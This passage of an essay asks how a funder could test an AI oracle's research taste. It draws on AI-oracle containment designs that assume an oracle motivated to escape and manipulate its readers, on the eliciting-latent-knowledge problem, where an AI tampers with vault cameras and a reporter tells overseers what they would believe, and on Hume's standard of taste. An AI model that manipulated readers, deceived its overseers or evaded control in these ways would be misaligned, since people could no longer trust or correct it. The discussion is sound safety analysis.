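Whenever the panel and the oracle disagreed, the charity could learn more by tossing a coin to decide whose choice to fund, and later comparing the success rates of the two groups. It still wouldn't know which of the twenty proposals was best in any one year, but it would learn whose advice to follow. This would take even longer than the earlier test, because the charity would have to estimate both success rates. To tell a rate of 70% from one of 60%, it would need about 356 projects in each group.

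A coin toss between two favourites would not remove the oracle's reason to lie, because the oracle would still influence which projects got a score. The charity could score the oracle only on projects drawn at random from all twenty. The oracle would then do best by being honest again, but the charity would have to fund some projects that nobody recommended.

### When the AI has changed

By the time the results arrive, the charity may be consulting a different AI. On TasteVal, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A record that takes eight years to collect would describe a model that its makers had replaced many times. Even ForecastBench, whose questions resolve much faster, ranks a new system on its main table only after 50 days.

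A newer model may not be as good as the one with the record. On TasteVal newer models usually were at least as good, but GPT-5.4 had a multiplier of 0.21, compared with 0.28 for the earlier GPT-5.2. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no evidence of improvement. Performance can also vary with a model's settings. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest, so a company could make its oracle worse just by lowering that setting.

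The charity could keep using the exact model and settings that produced the record, if the company still offered them, but the science would change. An oracle trained on papers up to 2026 would have no information about the discoveries of the next eight years, so its past successes would be weaker evidence about proposals that depended on those discoveries. Giving the oracle the new papers would mean relying on its judgement of material that was not part of the test.

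Repeated testing can partly make up for this when results come quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn can run TasteVal on each new model within days, so they don't have to assume that it inherited its predecessor's taste. If a choice takes eight years to resolve, the charity could test a new oracle only on quicker questions and would have to assume that skill at those carries over to slow ones.

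## The view that an oracle can be trusted for how it was built

Some researchers hope to trust an oracle because of how it was built. If its makers could establish that it always reports what it believes, people would have reason to take its answers seriously even when they could neither follow nor test them. The charity would have to confirm this one fact about the oracle instead of every answer. Similarly, a shopkeeper who has tested a kitchen scale with brass weights can trust it to weigh a fish, because the same spring weighs both.

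With this approach, the charity might even learn something about the nineteen projects it did not fund, which will never produce results. But an honest oracle with poor taste would sincerely recommend bad projects, so the charity would also need evidence that the oracle's beliefs are usually right. Results on quicker questions could supply some of that evidence, if skill at those questions carries over to slow ones.

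### An answer that may have no readers

An oracle can still affect the world through what people do with its answers. *Thinking inside the box* examined ways to control an oracle because a system far more intelligent than people could use this influence to pursue flawed goals. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs that would prevent this. They assumed the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, is motivated to escape, and could give at least one answer that would lead someone to release it.

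Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

1. Someone asks a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle writes its answer without knowing whether anyone will see it.
3. Usually its makers switch it off with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
4. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system waits for the true outcome, scores the answer and rewards the oracle.

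A manipulative answer gains the oracle nothing. If people read it, the reward is zero whatever they do next, and if nobody reads it, there is nobody to manipulate. The oracle does best by writing whatever would score highest if its answer stayed hidden. In symbols, its reward is

R = I × S(F, o).

Here I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. The best answer is the value the oracle expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

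That value may differ from the outcome when people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction became public, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, making the prediction public raised its profit to 7.8. The network learned only from its hidden predictions. Its error on those fell to zero, but its public predictions stayed wrong.

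An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that people read would have had a different incentive. It could have predicted that the same company would earn 10.5, and the company would then have earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The prediction would have been accurate only because people had read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers instead want a warning that turns out false because somebody acted on it.

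The counterfactual oracle removes the incentive to manipulate readers, but it needs questions whose answers eventually become known. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is useful only if people test the treatment whenever that answer stays hidden. The charity would then have to fund the enzyme project without seeing the oracle's answer, even though its panel had rejected the project. The charity also couldn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict what would happen after people read the second one's answer.

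If the charity asked ten questions a year and hid one answer in twenty, it would score one answer every two years, after an eight-year wait. It would never score the answer to the question it cares about most, which of the twenty proposals is best. The oracle would have no incentive to mislead anyone about that question or to get it right.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that its makers consider safe. The charity could let it name one proposal and nothing else. A choice among twenty proposals carries about 4.3 bits of information, which leaves very little room for manipulation. A full ranking would carry about 61 bits, because twenty proposals can be ranked in about 2.4 billion billion ways. Nobody knows how long a message must be before it becomes dangerous. Splitting a long answer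 between two oracles may not help, since each could supply half of a harmful message.

People always read this oracle's answer, so its choice can bring about its own success. The enzyme project might do well because the oracle's endorsement attracted better scientists.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest a way for a funder to score an oracle's choice of research project. The funder would fund a second project, drawn at random from the list, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one. The funder could make this comparison entirely subjectively.

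This would give the charity some evidence, but beating a random project is much easier than finding the best one. Leaving luck aside, an oracle that always chose the fifth-best of the twenty projects would win 15 of 19 comparisons. And if the panel judges which project did better, the oracle has an incentive to choose projects whose results will impress the panel.

### The diamond in the vault

Both designs reward an oracle for answers that somebody or something can score, in the hope that it will be just as honest about everything else. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it might not be. Latent knowledge here means facts that an AI has worked out but that people can't see.

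In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system then carries out the sequence whose forecast people would like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predictor must in some sense have registered the tampering, or it could not have forecast the picture. People would be safe if they could ask whether the diamond was still there and get an honest answer.

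So the developers add a reporter, a second part that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions. They train it on simple cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that happens. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. Christiano and colleagues call them the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond's location and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that.

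| What happened | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond is safe | Diamond | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| Clumsy theft | Empty stand | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| Theft with perfect tampering | Diamond | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

Training can include only cases like the first two, because people would label the last one wrongly. On 1,000 correctly labelled questions, both reporters would score 1,000. If people instead made the same predictable mistake in labelling 50 of them, the human simulator would copy the mistake and still score 1,000, while the direct translator would score 950. Training on such labels would therefore favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

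More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on them, since a sophisticated enough plan might fool every sensor at once.

If the charity trained an oracle on research questions that its panel can check, it could get either a direct translator or a human simulator. Asked about the enzyme, a direct translator would give its own view, while a human simulator would answer that the enzyme is a by-product, because the experts would conclude that. A human simulator in 1870 would likewise have answered that the aether exists, because physicists then believed it did.

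The charity's oracle disagreed with all five experts, so it isn't simply simulating this panel. It may still be simulating other people, such as those whose ratings its makers used in training.

### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

The vault is an illustration. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a general version. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the AI considers it at least as probable as any alternative. For a question about an unknown quantity Y, the answer y is honest if

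P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = z | what the AI observes)

for every other possible answer z, where P stands for the AI's own probabilities. An honest AI can therefore be wrong.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that labels computer code as correct or faulty while an engineer marks its labels. Suppose the engineer marks every label correctly during training, but would miss certain subtle faults that never come up there. They proved that if the training method doesn't favour any of the AIs that perform equally well, it may produce one that gives whatever label the engineer would approve. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that gets the best possible score will copy the engineer's judgement.

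In the case without mistakes, the theorem rules out certainty that training will produce an honest reporter, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. Neural networks also learn some patterns more easily than others, and honesty could be the easier pattern. The predictor in the vault has already located the diamond, so reporting where it is might take less computation than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues thought this plausible at first sight, but they examined a series of ways to make training favour honest reporters and argued that each was insufficient. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but Friedl and colleagues offered no solution in 2026.

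Better instruments can make some hidden facts visible. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. But people can have all the data and still not know what it means. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its operator laser measurements of its surroundings. The operator has the same numbers as the AI but cannot tell from them what shape an object is. If an oracle's taste works in the same way, no instrument would help the panel.

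### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, believes developers can build honesty into AI from the start. He calls his proposal Scientist AI and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), compares the system to a theoretical scientist, who forms hypotheses about the world but doesn't act in it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts the system with current assistants, which companies train to please people. That training teaches the assistants to care about the effects of their answers.

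Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the current version of this view in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Developers would begin by rewriting the training data to separate facts from claims. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* gives the example of "Newton has an apple" and "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as facts. Nearly everything else, including most of the scientific literature, would be recorded as something somebody said.

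The predictor then has to explain these records. If a textbook says that the enzyme is a by-product of the disease, one possible explanation is that the claim is true, and another is that the author copied an older book. The predictor must always include the truth of the claim among the possible explanations and give each one a probability. People can later ask it about the enzyme itself, rather than what a textbook would say.

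Suppose the predictor starts out giving a 50% chance that the enzyme is a by-product. It estimates that textbooks would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because authors copy one another. Once it has read the textbook, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

A system trained to imitate textbooks would repeat the claim, but one that reasoned this way could disagree with all five experts if it had good evidence from elsewhere. Training is meant to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probability each statement should have given all the data. Bengio and colleagues accept that these probabilities can be wrong if the data are poor or the starting assumptions are bad.

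They also want to prevent the predictor from acquiring hidden goals. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), a talk on the proposal, Bengio used Go to explain why he thinks such goals would be unlikely to arise. If only one move in 100 is good, and winning takes 100 good moves, a random player would win once in 10²⁰⁰ games. A predictor that secretly steered people towards a goal would have to give many wrong answers that fitted together, so he expects such predictors to be similarly rare.

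Training doesn't choose predictors at random, however. AlphaGo found rare winning strategies because its training rewarded winning. Bengio and colleagues would therefore forbid any reward that depends on what happens after people use a prediction. They proved that

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

A dangerous predictor here is one that would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit, even with a filter that withholds risky answers. If untrained predictors are grouped by their distance from the ideal probabilities, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.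 The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, and recommending the wrong research project would usually be one.

### Objections to Scientist AI

Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems without goals, and they name Scientist AI. One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, also co-wrote Bengio's 2026 paper. The worry is that, because people were able to verify every fact in the training data, the predictor might learn that "X is true" means "people would verify X", which would make it a human simulator again.

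Bengio and colleagues reply that facts usually explain the data better. If 50 laboratories independently report that enzyme levels rise early, the simplest explanation is that they do rise. Explaining each report by its author's habits and motives would take 50 separate stories. This argument is good where many independent records exist, but weaker where a whole field has repeated the same untested belief. Bengio and colleagues treat their claim as an assumption that experiments must check. They say that the problem of latent knowledge is "not fully resolved", because a model might have beliefs that it cannot express in words. Bengio has also said that the hardest part of the plan might be keeping the meanings of the model's statements from drifting.

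In his talk he stopped short of claiming that the predictor would be completely honest. He expects that, with enough data and computing power, people could trust it whenever it is confident that a statement is true or false. But it might answer "unknown" even when it has the answer. In the worst case, it would confirm only what people would accept as a sound deduction. That may be enough for safety, since people can refuse any action that the predictor doesn't confirm is safe, but such an oracle would be little help to the charity.

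Other critics doubt that the predictor would stay free of goals. In a discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader argued that a powerful enough system would form hypotheses about itself, and could end up with the equivalent of persistent goals wherever its model of the world was inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues agree that the predictor could forecast the effects of its own answers, but they argue that training would never reward it for those effects.

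*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that AIs learn new causal models through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that Bengio wants to avoid, and that his predictor would learn only which things tend to occur together. The predictor could learn about causes from other people's experiments if its data included them. But it could not try something to see what happened, which is how researchers develop much of their taste.

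The plan is also far from complete. Bengio and colleagues say what rewriting the data must achieve, but they don't give a finished method. According to a summary of an April 2026 interview by Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a system on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Wiblin noted that some critics expect LawZero's system to arrive too late to matter.

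### Consistency tests

The charity could test an existing oracle for one kind of error without knowing any right answers. Let A be the claim that the enzyme project will lead to a treatment, and B the claim that regulators will approve a treatment for the disease within ten years. Whatever the facts are,

P(A) ≥ P(A and B),

because A happens every time that A and B both happen. If the oracle gives A a 30% chance and "A and B" a 40% chance, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. The panel can see this without knowing anything about the enzyme.

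An oracle that bet according to those numbers would certainly lose money. It would sell a $30 ticket that pays $100 if A happens, and buy a $40 ticket that pays $100 if both happen. It would be $10 down and could never win the money back, since it would owe $100 on the first ticket whenever it collected on the second.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of such tests, called ACCoRD, in a wider index of how well AI models reason about questions that experiments can't settle. ACCoRD has nearly 14,000 tests of 18 types, all written by AI models and screened automatically. Cooper and colleagues checked and approved 567 of them, and only those count towards the index. A test may put its questions to separate copies of the same model, so that one copy cannot adjust its answer to fit another's. A perfectly consistent model would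 score 100, and in August 2026 the best models scored well below that.

Cooper and colleagues think that a model's inconsistency on a set of questions is a good sign that people should not, by default, trust its reasoning about those questions. Inconsistency is not necessarily a sign of dishonesty, because an oracle might faithfully report beliefs that are themselves inconsistent.

Passing these tests shows much less. The charity could ask its oracle to compare the twenty proposals two at a time, which takes 190 questions, and look for circles, such as preferring the enzyme to the gene therapy, the gene therapy to a vaccine, and the vaccine to the enzyme. There are 1,140 groups of three proposals, and an oracle that answered at random would go in a circle in about 285 of them. An oracle with a settled ranking would never do so, even if it ranked the proposals alphabetically.

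A human simulator could also pass a consistency test. In the vault example, Christiano and colleagues assume that people reason with a consistent set of probabilities, so a reporter that copied those people would be perfectly consistent but still wrong about the diamond.

Consistency is more useful when it connects a claim nobody can check to one that somebody can. Suppose the oracle says there is a 60% chance that the enzyme causes the disease, and that if it does, there is a 95% chance that enzyme levels rise before the first symptoms. To be consistent, the oracle must give at least a 57% chance (0.6 × 0.95) that levels rise early, and a technician can test whether they do. One result would prove little, but if it made 100 unrelated claims of this kind and only 30 of the predicted signs appeared, the charity would know that the oracle was overconfident, even if nobody learned which of the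 100 causes were real.

### Evidence from inside the model

Friedl and colleagues' theorem covers only training that depends on an AI's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internal activity. That activity can contain knowledge people lack, as the chess ideas from AlphaZero showed. Friedl and colleagues cite recent methods that predict what a language model believes, and suggest that developers could use them to give feedback in training.

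In a simple version, researchers record a model's internal activity while it reads thousands of statements that they know to be true or false. They look for a pattern that separates the true statements from the false ones, then check for that pattern when the model reads a statement that nobody can verify.

Access to the model's internal activity does not by itself solve the problem. The reporter in the vault can use everything the predictor has calculated, and it may still learn to simulate a person. A pattern that separates true statements from false ones may instead be separating statements people believe from those they don't, because the researchers' beliefs were correct for every statement in the test. Friedl and colleagues also caution that an AI may not have beliefs in a form that anyone can interpret.

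Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by choosing statements on which belief and truth differ. For example, many people think that bats are blind, but zoologists know that they aren't. A pattern that marks "bats are blind" as false is not just tracking popular opinion, but it may still be tracking expert opinion. Researchers can't rule that out in the same way, because nobody can list the statements on which all of today's experts are wrong.

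Researchers can also test these methods by hiding knowledge in a model and checking whether the methods find it. A success would be good evidence that a method can recover that kind of knowledge, such as a fact the model has learned not to mention. It would be weaker evidence that the method can recover an oracle's sense that one project is more promising than another, which may draw on thousands of papers and may not resemble a stored fact.

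Scientists' past mistakes might provide a harder test. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1887 and look inside it for signs of doubt about the aether. Finding such signs would give them one example of a method detecting a better belief than the experts held. If they found none, they could not tell whether the method had failed or the model contained no such doubt.

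## The view that research taste has no standard outside people

Everyone discussed so far assumes that there is a fact about whether the oracle's taste is better than the panel's, and that the difficulty is finding it out. Some people doubt that there is such a fact, because what is worth knowing depends partly on what people care about. On this view, a judgement that no person could ever come to share might reflect a different taste rather than a better one.

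Suppose an oracle advised the charity to give up on the disease and count the grains of sand on a beach. The project would probably succeed, and the count might be exact. But if nobody could see the point of it, however long the oracle explained, it would be hard to say what made the oracle right to call it the best project.

### Hume's true judges

David Hume discussed a similar puzzle about literature and art in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). At most one of a thousand different opinions about the same matter of fact can be right, because opinions refer to something beyond themselves. Feelings don't, so a thousand different feelings about the same poem could all be right. Yet Hume also thought that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton was as absurd as saying a molehill was as high as a mountain.

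His solution was that some people are better placed to judge than others. The standard of taste is the "joint verdict" of true judges, and Hume gives five marks by which to recognise them:

- Strong sense: they can follow how the parts of a work fit together and whether it achieves its purpose.
- Delicacy: they notice small qualities that other people miss.
- Practice: they have long experience of the art in question.
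- Comparison: they have weighed many works against one another. People who have seen little painting may admire even a crude one.
- Freedom from prejudice: they set aside friendships, rivalries and the habits of their own time and country.

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume adds that the two men's taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, but convincing the bystanders would have been harder.

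### The charge of circularity

Many have accused Hume of arguing in a circle. In the philosopher Peter Kivy's version of the charge, quoted in *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023), good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and people with the five marks are those who approve good works. If that is Hume's argument, nobody can pick out the judges without already knowing which works are good. The charity would be in the same circle if it chose its panel for having backed good projects, when its only evidence that those projects were good was that the panel had backed them.

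Kivy thought Hume could avoid this problem. People can find out whether critics are sensible and unprejudiced without deciding which works are good, and Kivy believed they could infer a critic's delicacy of taste from the critic's general emotional sensitivity. Windsor finds little support for that inference. Hume advised emotionally sensitive people to cultivate their taste, which suggests that they didn't already have it.

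Jeffrey Wieand replied that the circle affects only the search for true judges. Their verdicts might still make some works good and others bad, even if nobody knew who the judges were. Windsor answers that this would leave people with a useless standard and no reason to believe in it. A third defender, James Noxon, thought the circle simply describes history, since connoisseurs preserve great works and earn their reputations by appreciating them. But describing how critics become famous does not show that some people's taste is better than others', which is what Hume wanted to show.

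Windsor's own reply depends on the test of time. Homer pleased audiences in ancient Athens and still did in Hume's London. Works that last like this give people evidence of what generally pleases that doesn't depend on any special group of judges, and people can use it to test a critic. In Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, for example, one disciple's far hand is too large. A critic who notices this and gets others to agree that it is a fault has shown finer perception than theirs.

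The test can be very slow. Windsor notes that Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and that his reputation did not recover until the early twentieth. A funder who needed a settled verdict on him would have waited more than 200 years.

More recent critics of Hume see a regress instead of a circle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*. Someone has to decide whether a critic is delicate enough and has made the right comparisons, and that decision seems to need another good judge. Hume answers that these are questions of fact, which people can argue about in the ordinary way, and that everyone agrees a person with such qualities judges better. Windsor doubts that everyone agrees. He suggests that people who are too intoxicated to have much good sense may best appreciate some kinds of dance music.

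### A judge whose discernment nobody shares

In the story of the barrel, the two men were right before anyone could confirm it, and an oracle that detects a faint pattern in thousands of patient records could be right in the same way. The charity's old blood samples confirmed the claim that enzyme levels rise early, as the key confirmed the two men's judgement.

But the key showed only that the wine had been in contact with iron and leather, not that those flavours made it worse. Hume based that judgement on human nature. He thought some qualities please people and others displease them because of how the human mind is made, and he compared this standard to treating the colours a healthy eye sees in daylight as the true ones. If an AI with a very different mind preferred wine that tasted of iron, people would have no reason to conclude that iron improves wine.

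Hume also expected true judges to win other people over, since many people with only a faint sense of beauty can enjoy a fine passage once somebody points it out. An oracle could therefore be far ahead of every expert today and still meet Hume's standard, if people came to share its verdicts after enough explanation and experience. But if no person could ever share them, however well informed, there would be no grounds on Hume's account for calling the oracle's taste better.

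Even two true judges may differ without either being at fault. Hume's example is a reader who prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Similarly, one researcher may care most about deep explanations and another about quick cures. If an oracle agreed with one of them, that would not show that the other was mistaken.

*The Algorithmic Eye*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that language models may come closer to Hume's true judges than any person does, because they have read far more, can compare works instantly and have no friends or rivals to favour. One objection is that models don't feel anything. The essay replies that they have learned from the record of what people admired, and so reflect human feeling without having any.

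A model like that could still be better than every individual expert. Suppose experts eventually agree on which of two projects was more worthwhile. Each expert's first opinion matches the final verdict 80% of the time, and the model's matches it 95% of the time. The model is then a better judge than any of them, and people can confirm this by waiting for the verdicts. But it could not be better than the final verdict, because on this view that verdict is the only standard.

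### What mathematics is for

Mathematicians now have a practical reason to argue about whether research taste has a standard outside people. AI systems solve famous problems, and checking a proof in Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and 24 others, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using them as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the ideas, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. They warn that mass-producing true-or-false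 answers could "destroy fertile ground", and that an AI's ideas would never become fully alive without mathematicians willing to develop them.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agreed with much of the letter but not with its main argument. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while others mainly want understanding and value problems as a means to it. Gowers thinks mathematicians fall all along this spectrum, and he didn't want to tell a large fraction of them, including himself, that their temperament was wrong.

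He does agree that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those numbers differ by 2 each time. For nth powers, the differences after n steps all equal n! (1 × 2 × … × n). He never proved the theorem this way, but he later understood polynomials much better than he otherwise would have. If an oracle had given him a proof, the problem would have been solved but he wouldn't have learned this, so the value of work on a problem can depend on who does it.

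Braverman (2026) goes further in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, arguing that deciding which mathematics is worth doing is a central part of a mathematician's job. Mathematicians used to rely largely on difficulty to decide, because a result that overcame a notorious obstacle usually mattered. Now that machines can prove hard theorems on demand, mathematicians have to decide openly what they value.

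Critics may call this moving the goalposts, and Braverman thinks mathematicians should be comfortable doing so. If someone invented alchemy at noon, he writes, nobody would blame appraisers for lowering the price of gold by dinner. Most theorems have no direct practical use, and he believes their significance comes from the value people assign to them. People can use AI to explore and evaluate questions, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". Some mathematicians care most about understanding, and others about competition, joy, education or applications. He wants the community to decide how to combine these.

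If Braverman is right, an AI that claimed better strategic taste in pure mathematics than all mathematicians would be like a friend who claimed to know what you want better than you do. Such a friend is sometimes right, for example in expecting you to hate a party you insist on going to, but only because you do turn out to hate it.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "not canonical but relative", since mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand. He also sees value in discovering truths people may be unable to understand. Finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that satellites now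 do it. His argument is a good reply to the view that a proof is worthless until people follow it. But the truths he welcomes are those "that we find useful", so he too judges them partly by what people want.

What mathematicians want also changes. Newton developed calculus using algebra but refused to publish it until he could present it geometrically, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025). Later mathematicians dropped that requirement. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh expects reasoning machines to change what mathematics is, and thinks mathematicians will have to renegotiate its definition among themselves and with society.

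### Which verdict would count

If people's verdicts are the standard, someone has to decide which verdicts count, because what people praise may differ from what they reward. M. Levent Doğan, in the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but points out that universities have long judged mathematicians by their publication lists. An AI that learned from hiring decisions would develop a different taste from one that learned from the medallists' declaration.

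The same person may also give different verdicts at different times. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas from 0 to 10, and then a second set of seven, typically about three weeks later. Six ideas in each set came from an AI. The seventh came from a recent paper in the researcher's own field and was the same both times. Nobody told the researchers that an idea would reappear.

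The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be due to chance. Individual scores changed much more. Their reliability was about 0.59, where 1 means that everyone repeated their first score exactly and 0 means that the first scores did not help predict the second. A researcher's score would so have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the researcher had changed their mind.

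The researchers' priorities were steadier, and they gave about the same weight to qualities such as originality and feasibility both times. Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to match the first set of scores and used it to choose ideas for the second round of scoring. The new ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared once the team adjusted for the change in how people scored the repeated idea.

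Zhang and colleagues call these changes drift, but much of the variation may be random. If so, the natural standard would be a researcher's average verdict over many occasions. If each score is a settled opinion plus random error, a single score correlates with that opinion at about √0.59, or 0.77. An AI whose scores correlated more strongly with it would be a better guide to what researchers think than their own scores on any one day.

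If people's standards change, averaging their ratings would mix old standards with new ones. The latest rating isn't always the best either. A researcher may have learned something since the first rating, or may just be tired. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that seeing the AI's ideas had changed how people judged the human one. This is a serious problem if approval is the standard, because an oracle could then meet the standard by changing what people approve of.

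A reasonable answer, based on Hume's marks, is to count only the verdicts people reach when they are well informed, unhurried and unprejudiced. But the charity has no record of such verdicts on its twenty proposals. It would have to predict them, and its panel and its oracle might predict different verdicts.

### The aether

The main objection to this view is that some research directions work and others fail, whatever anyone prefers. The physicists of 1870 had several of the qualities Hume looked for in a good judge, since they were able and experienced and had compared rival theories of light. Yet they agreed, wrongly, that light travelled through the luminiferous aether.

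Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tested the idea in 1887. They split a beam of light, sent the two halves along perpendicular paths and recombined them, which produced a pattern of bright and dark bands. If the Earth was moving through the aether, its motion would delay one half more than the other. Turning the apparatus through 90 degrees would then shift the pattern by about

2Lv² / (λc²) = 0.4 of the distance between bands.

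Here L is the length of each path (11 metres), v is the Earth's speed around the Sun (30 kilometres a second), λ is the wavelength of the light and c is its speed. Michelson and Morley found less than a twentieth of the expected shift, and physicists could not have changed that reading by agreeing with one another.

This would not have troubled Hume, because he applied his standard to feelings and treated the existence of things as a matter of fact. He even thought scientific theories were less durable than literary reputations, since later theories had replaced those of Aristotle and Descartes while readers still admired Virgil. So Hume's account doesn't support the claim that a scientific theory is good because the best scientists approve of it.

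The aether also shows that research based on a false belief isn't always wasted effort. An oracle that knew in 1870 that there was no aether might still have recommended Michelson and Morley's experiment, because the result would expose the mistake. But it would probably have advised physicists against building elaborate mechanical models of the aether, most of which led to nothing useful.

One of those models unexpectedly led to a new branch of mathematics. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in the aether. This led his friend Peter Guthrie Tait to begin classifying knots, which mathematicians still study. A sufficiently good oracle could have predicted both that the model would fail in physics and that it would lead to knot theory. But a physicist and a mathematician could know all this and still disagree about whether the work had been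 worthwhile, without either being wrong about any fact.

### Separating facts from worth

Strategic taste therefore combines two kinds of judgement. Some parts concern facts, such as whether a project will work and what it will lead to. Another part concerns how much each result would be worth. In symbols,

value of a project = sum over possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × worth of the outcome).

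Suppose the oracle gives the enzyme project a 30% chance of producing a drug that gives 100,000 older patients one more healthy year each. It gives the gene therapy a 50% chance of giving 1,000 children with a rare form of the disease 50 more healthy years each. The expected gain is 30,000 healthy years from the enzyme project (0.3 × 100,000) and 25,000 from the gene therapy (0.5 × 1,000 × 50). If every year counts equally, the charity should choose the enzyme project.

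The gene therapy comes out ahead if the charity counts a child's year as worth more than 1.2 times an older patient's. The oracle can calculate that threshold, but it could not learn from better knowledge of enzymes whether a child's year should count for more or less than that.

Now suppose the panel counts all years equally but thinks the enzyme project has only a 5% chance of success. It would value the project at 5,000 years and choose the gene therapy. If the oracle's estimate of 30% is more accurate, the panel has made a mistake by its own standards. An AI could be better than every expert at avoiding mistakes like this, and results could in principle show that it was.

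AI could also help people decide what things are worth. It might show the panel that two of its priorities conflict, or predict that the charity would later regret a choice. An AI could become better than people at predicting how they will feel about a choice, because that is a matter of fact. But it would still be predicting their values, and they could reject a prediction that came true only because the AI had persuaded them to feel that way.

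Unlike Hume, some people believe there are facts about worth that don't depend on anyone's feelings. They will think an AI could surpass people at judging worth too. But they would need to explain what could confirm that it had, since no experiment measures how much a result ought to matter.

Research judgement involves both facts and worth, and the balance varies between subjects. In pure mathematics much of the judgement is about worth, although some of it is about facts, such as whether a method will solve other problems. In medicine people mostly agree on what they want, so more of their disagreements are about facts. The panel's objection to the enzyme project is a claim about the disease, so it can be false whatever the experts value.

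## Can agreement with human experts reveal taste better than theirs?

Few research choices get a clear result, so people who test an AI's taste often compare its choices with those of human experts. The charity could do this with old proposals. An expert and the oracle would each pick the better proposal in 100 pairs, and the oracle would get a point whenever they agreed. Jaffe and Sherburn instead scored experiments on their results, but they needed problems that a program could score.

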